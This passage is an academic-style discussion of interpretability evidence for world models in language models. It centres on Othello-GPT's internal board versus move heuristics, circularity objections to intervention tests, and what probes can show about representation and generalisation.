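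To test whether these neurons mattered, the researchers switched off those associated with a particular pattern. For moves to the 48 squares outside the centre of the board, this reduced the move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons evidently had the expected effect, but the move usually remained fairly probable without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms must also contribute.

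General-purpose language models contain heuristics too. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied simple arithmetic in several such models. They found neurons that respond to particular patterns in the numbers, such as one of them falling within a certain range, and concluded that combinations of these neurons produce most of the correct answers. Suppose that for 47 + 35 one rule favours answers between 75 and 90 and another favours answers ending in 2. Only 82 satisfies both, although neither rule computes the sum.

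### A board computed by heuristics

A network can have both a board representation and a set of heuristics, because the representation is what it stores and the heuristics are how it calculates and uses what it stores. The definition of a world model by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg requires only that a simple function can recover the state from the activations, however many rules the network uses to compute them. Singh and colleagues found that their decision trees worked about as well when they based the questions on the network's internal board instead of the real one. We would expect this result if rules in the later layers used a board that the earlier layers had computed.

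A comment on the post by Lin and colleagues argues that a transformer may have to use heuristics. A person can update the board after every move, but the network completes its internal board only in its later layers, and its earlier layers cannot access that completed board when they process the next move. They have to compute which discs have flipped from incomplete information about earlier boards. Exact shortcuts exist for simpler domains such as the line, but the general method treats each move as a function from states to states, which is impractical for Othello because it has far too many boards to list.

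The network may also have a way of choosing moves that doesn't need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of the game, the network often identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where its internal board was first completely correct. This was still true when they checked only the squares that made the moves legal. Many of the empty squares are legal moves at this stage, so simple rules may be enough to find them. Yet edits to the internal board still worked at this stage, with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edits. The network apparently uses both the board and the simpler rules.

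The disagreement about heuristics is therefore mostly about how well the network would handle unfamiliar cases. Mitchell compares a board computed by heuristics to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles, and doubts that the network could adapt to a ten-by-ten board. Testing it on such a board without further training would be unfair, because it has no tokens for the extra squares. Its success on impossible boards is some evidence that the heuristics are not very fragile, but each of those boards differed from an ordinary one by a single square, and boards that differ in many squares would be a harder test.

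The network's size may also matter. Lin and colleagues point out that a network as large as Othello-GPT can learn chess, a far more complicated game, so Othello-GPT has plenty of room for special rules. A smaller network might have to learn a more compact method.

### Similar answers from different internals

Networks can give the same answers by different methods. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Belinda Li, Zifan Carl Guo and Jacob Andreas trained language models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. The models learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring rearrangements into larger ones, much like the shortcut that combines moves on the line into pairs and then fours. Others used a heuristic to rule out some orders, then a similar method to choose among those left. With three objects, for instance, knowing whether the number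 of swaps is even or odd rules out three of the six possible orders.

Models that combined rearrangements from the start tended to generalise better, but a tester who used only familiar sequences might not have noticed the difference.

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues described a more extreme case in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They compared pairs of small networks that drew the same picture by calculating the colour of each point. One network in each pair came from a website where people selected pictures they liked and the site produced variations of the networks behind them. The researchers trained the other to reproduce the finished picture. In a network from the website that drew a skull, changing one number could open and close the mouth. Similar changes to the network trained to copy the skull distorted the picture in less meaningful ways. The researchers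 call this disorganised structure a "fractured entangled representation" and suggest that it might make large models worse at generalising and learning, though experiments on networks that each draw one picture can't establish that.

Here a tester could compare the networks at every point of the picture, find no important difference, and still not know which had the more orderly internal structure. The structural difference appears only when someone alters the networks or trains them on something new.

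Language models that perform similarly may also be similar internally. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* found that the activations of different language models trained on Othello matched closely after a linear transformation. However, the comparison used each model's last layer, from which the model calculates its output directly. Models that give similar probabilities to the same moves are likely to match there even if they calculated those probabilities differently. The models were almost perfect at predicting one move but did less well when they had to produce two in a row, with error rates from 2.8% to 6.2% even with the full set of synthetic games.

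### Whether intervention tests are circular

Richens and colleagues argue that using interventions to prove that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. Researchers who edit an agent's internal representation of a board expect the agent to choose moves that suit the edited board. Richens and colleagues say this assumes that the agent would still perform well if its circumstances changed. A theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that such an agent must have a causal model of its environment, so the researchers would be assuming what they set out to prove.

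The objection does not apply to the Othello experiments, because the researchers measured the model's response instead of assuming it would be appropriate. The edits could have changed the probe's answers without affecting the model's predictions, in which case the average number of errors would have stayed at about 2.7. Yetman also points out that scientists in many fields find causes by changing one thing and observing what else changes. Having a hypothesis about the result does not make such an experiment circular.

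A weaker form of the objection is harder to answer. If an edit fails, researchers can say that they chose the wrong probe, the wrong layer or too small a change, and the history of "mine" and "yours" shows that such explanations are sometimes right. But if they count every success as evidence of a representation and explain away every failure, no result can count against the claim that the model has one. They can reduce this problem by choosing the probe, layers and size of the edit before looking at the final test cases, and by making random changes of the same size as a control.

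Richens and colleagues also question whether a world model found with a probe belongs to the agent, the probe or both. Researchers do supply part of the correspondence between Othello-GPT and the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) includes in this part the convention that links each token to a square and the rule that turns a sequence of moves into a board. But neither determines which moves Othello-GPT predicts after an edit, so they do not explain why its predictions fit the new board.

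A further check is to edit the activations without using the original probe. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) trains a separate function to produce activations for any desired state and substitutes them for the network's own. That function might only recall activations from similar training examples, so the paper also tests replacing the activations with the average for the ten most similar training states. In Othello, this simpler method never produced a successful edit.

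### Which premises internal evidence can support

Probes and interventions are most useful for testing the explanation premise, that nothing simpler than a representation of the domain explains a model's success. In Othello-GPT, they show that an internal representation of the board influences the model's predictions in ways that memorised games or a few surface features could not easily explain. The network may also use simpler rules late in the game, so the board representation may not explain every prediction.

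Probes and interventions support the premise that a model represents a domain only relative to a definition of representation. Othello-GPT's encoding of the board appears to meet Yetman's conditions, because probes can decode it and edits to it change the network's behaviour appropriately. It would not satisfy Bickhard, who requires that success or failure matter to the system, or Fenoglio, who requires that the system have a place in a community of speakers. Further probes could not settle that disagreement. For someone who thinks that representing a domain is having the right dispositions, the internal evidence matters only because it helps predict the model's answers in untested cases.

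Such predictions are relevant to the coverage premise, that the tested cases show how a model behaves across the domain. Knowing how a network works can help researchers choose which cases to test. In Othello-GPT, they could look for boards on which several of the fallible rules give the same wrong answer, and check whether the network's rare illegal moves occur there. Probes and edits cannot establish the coverage premise by themselves, because researchers try them on a sample of cases too.
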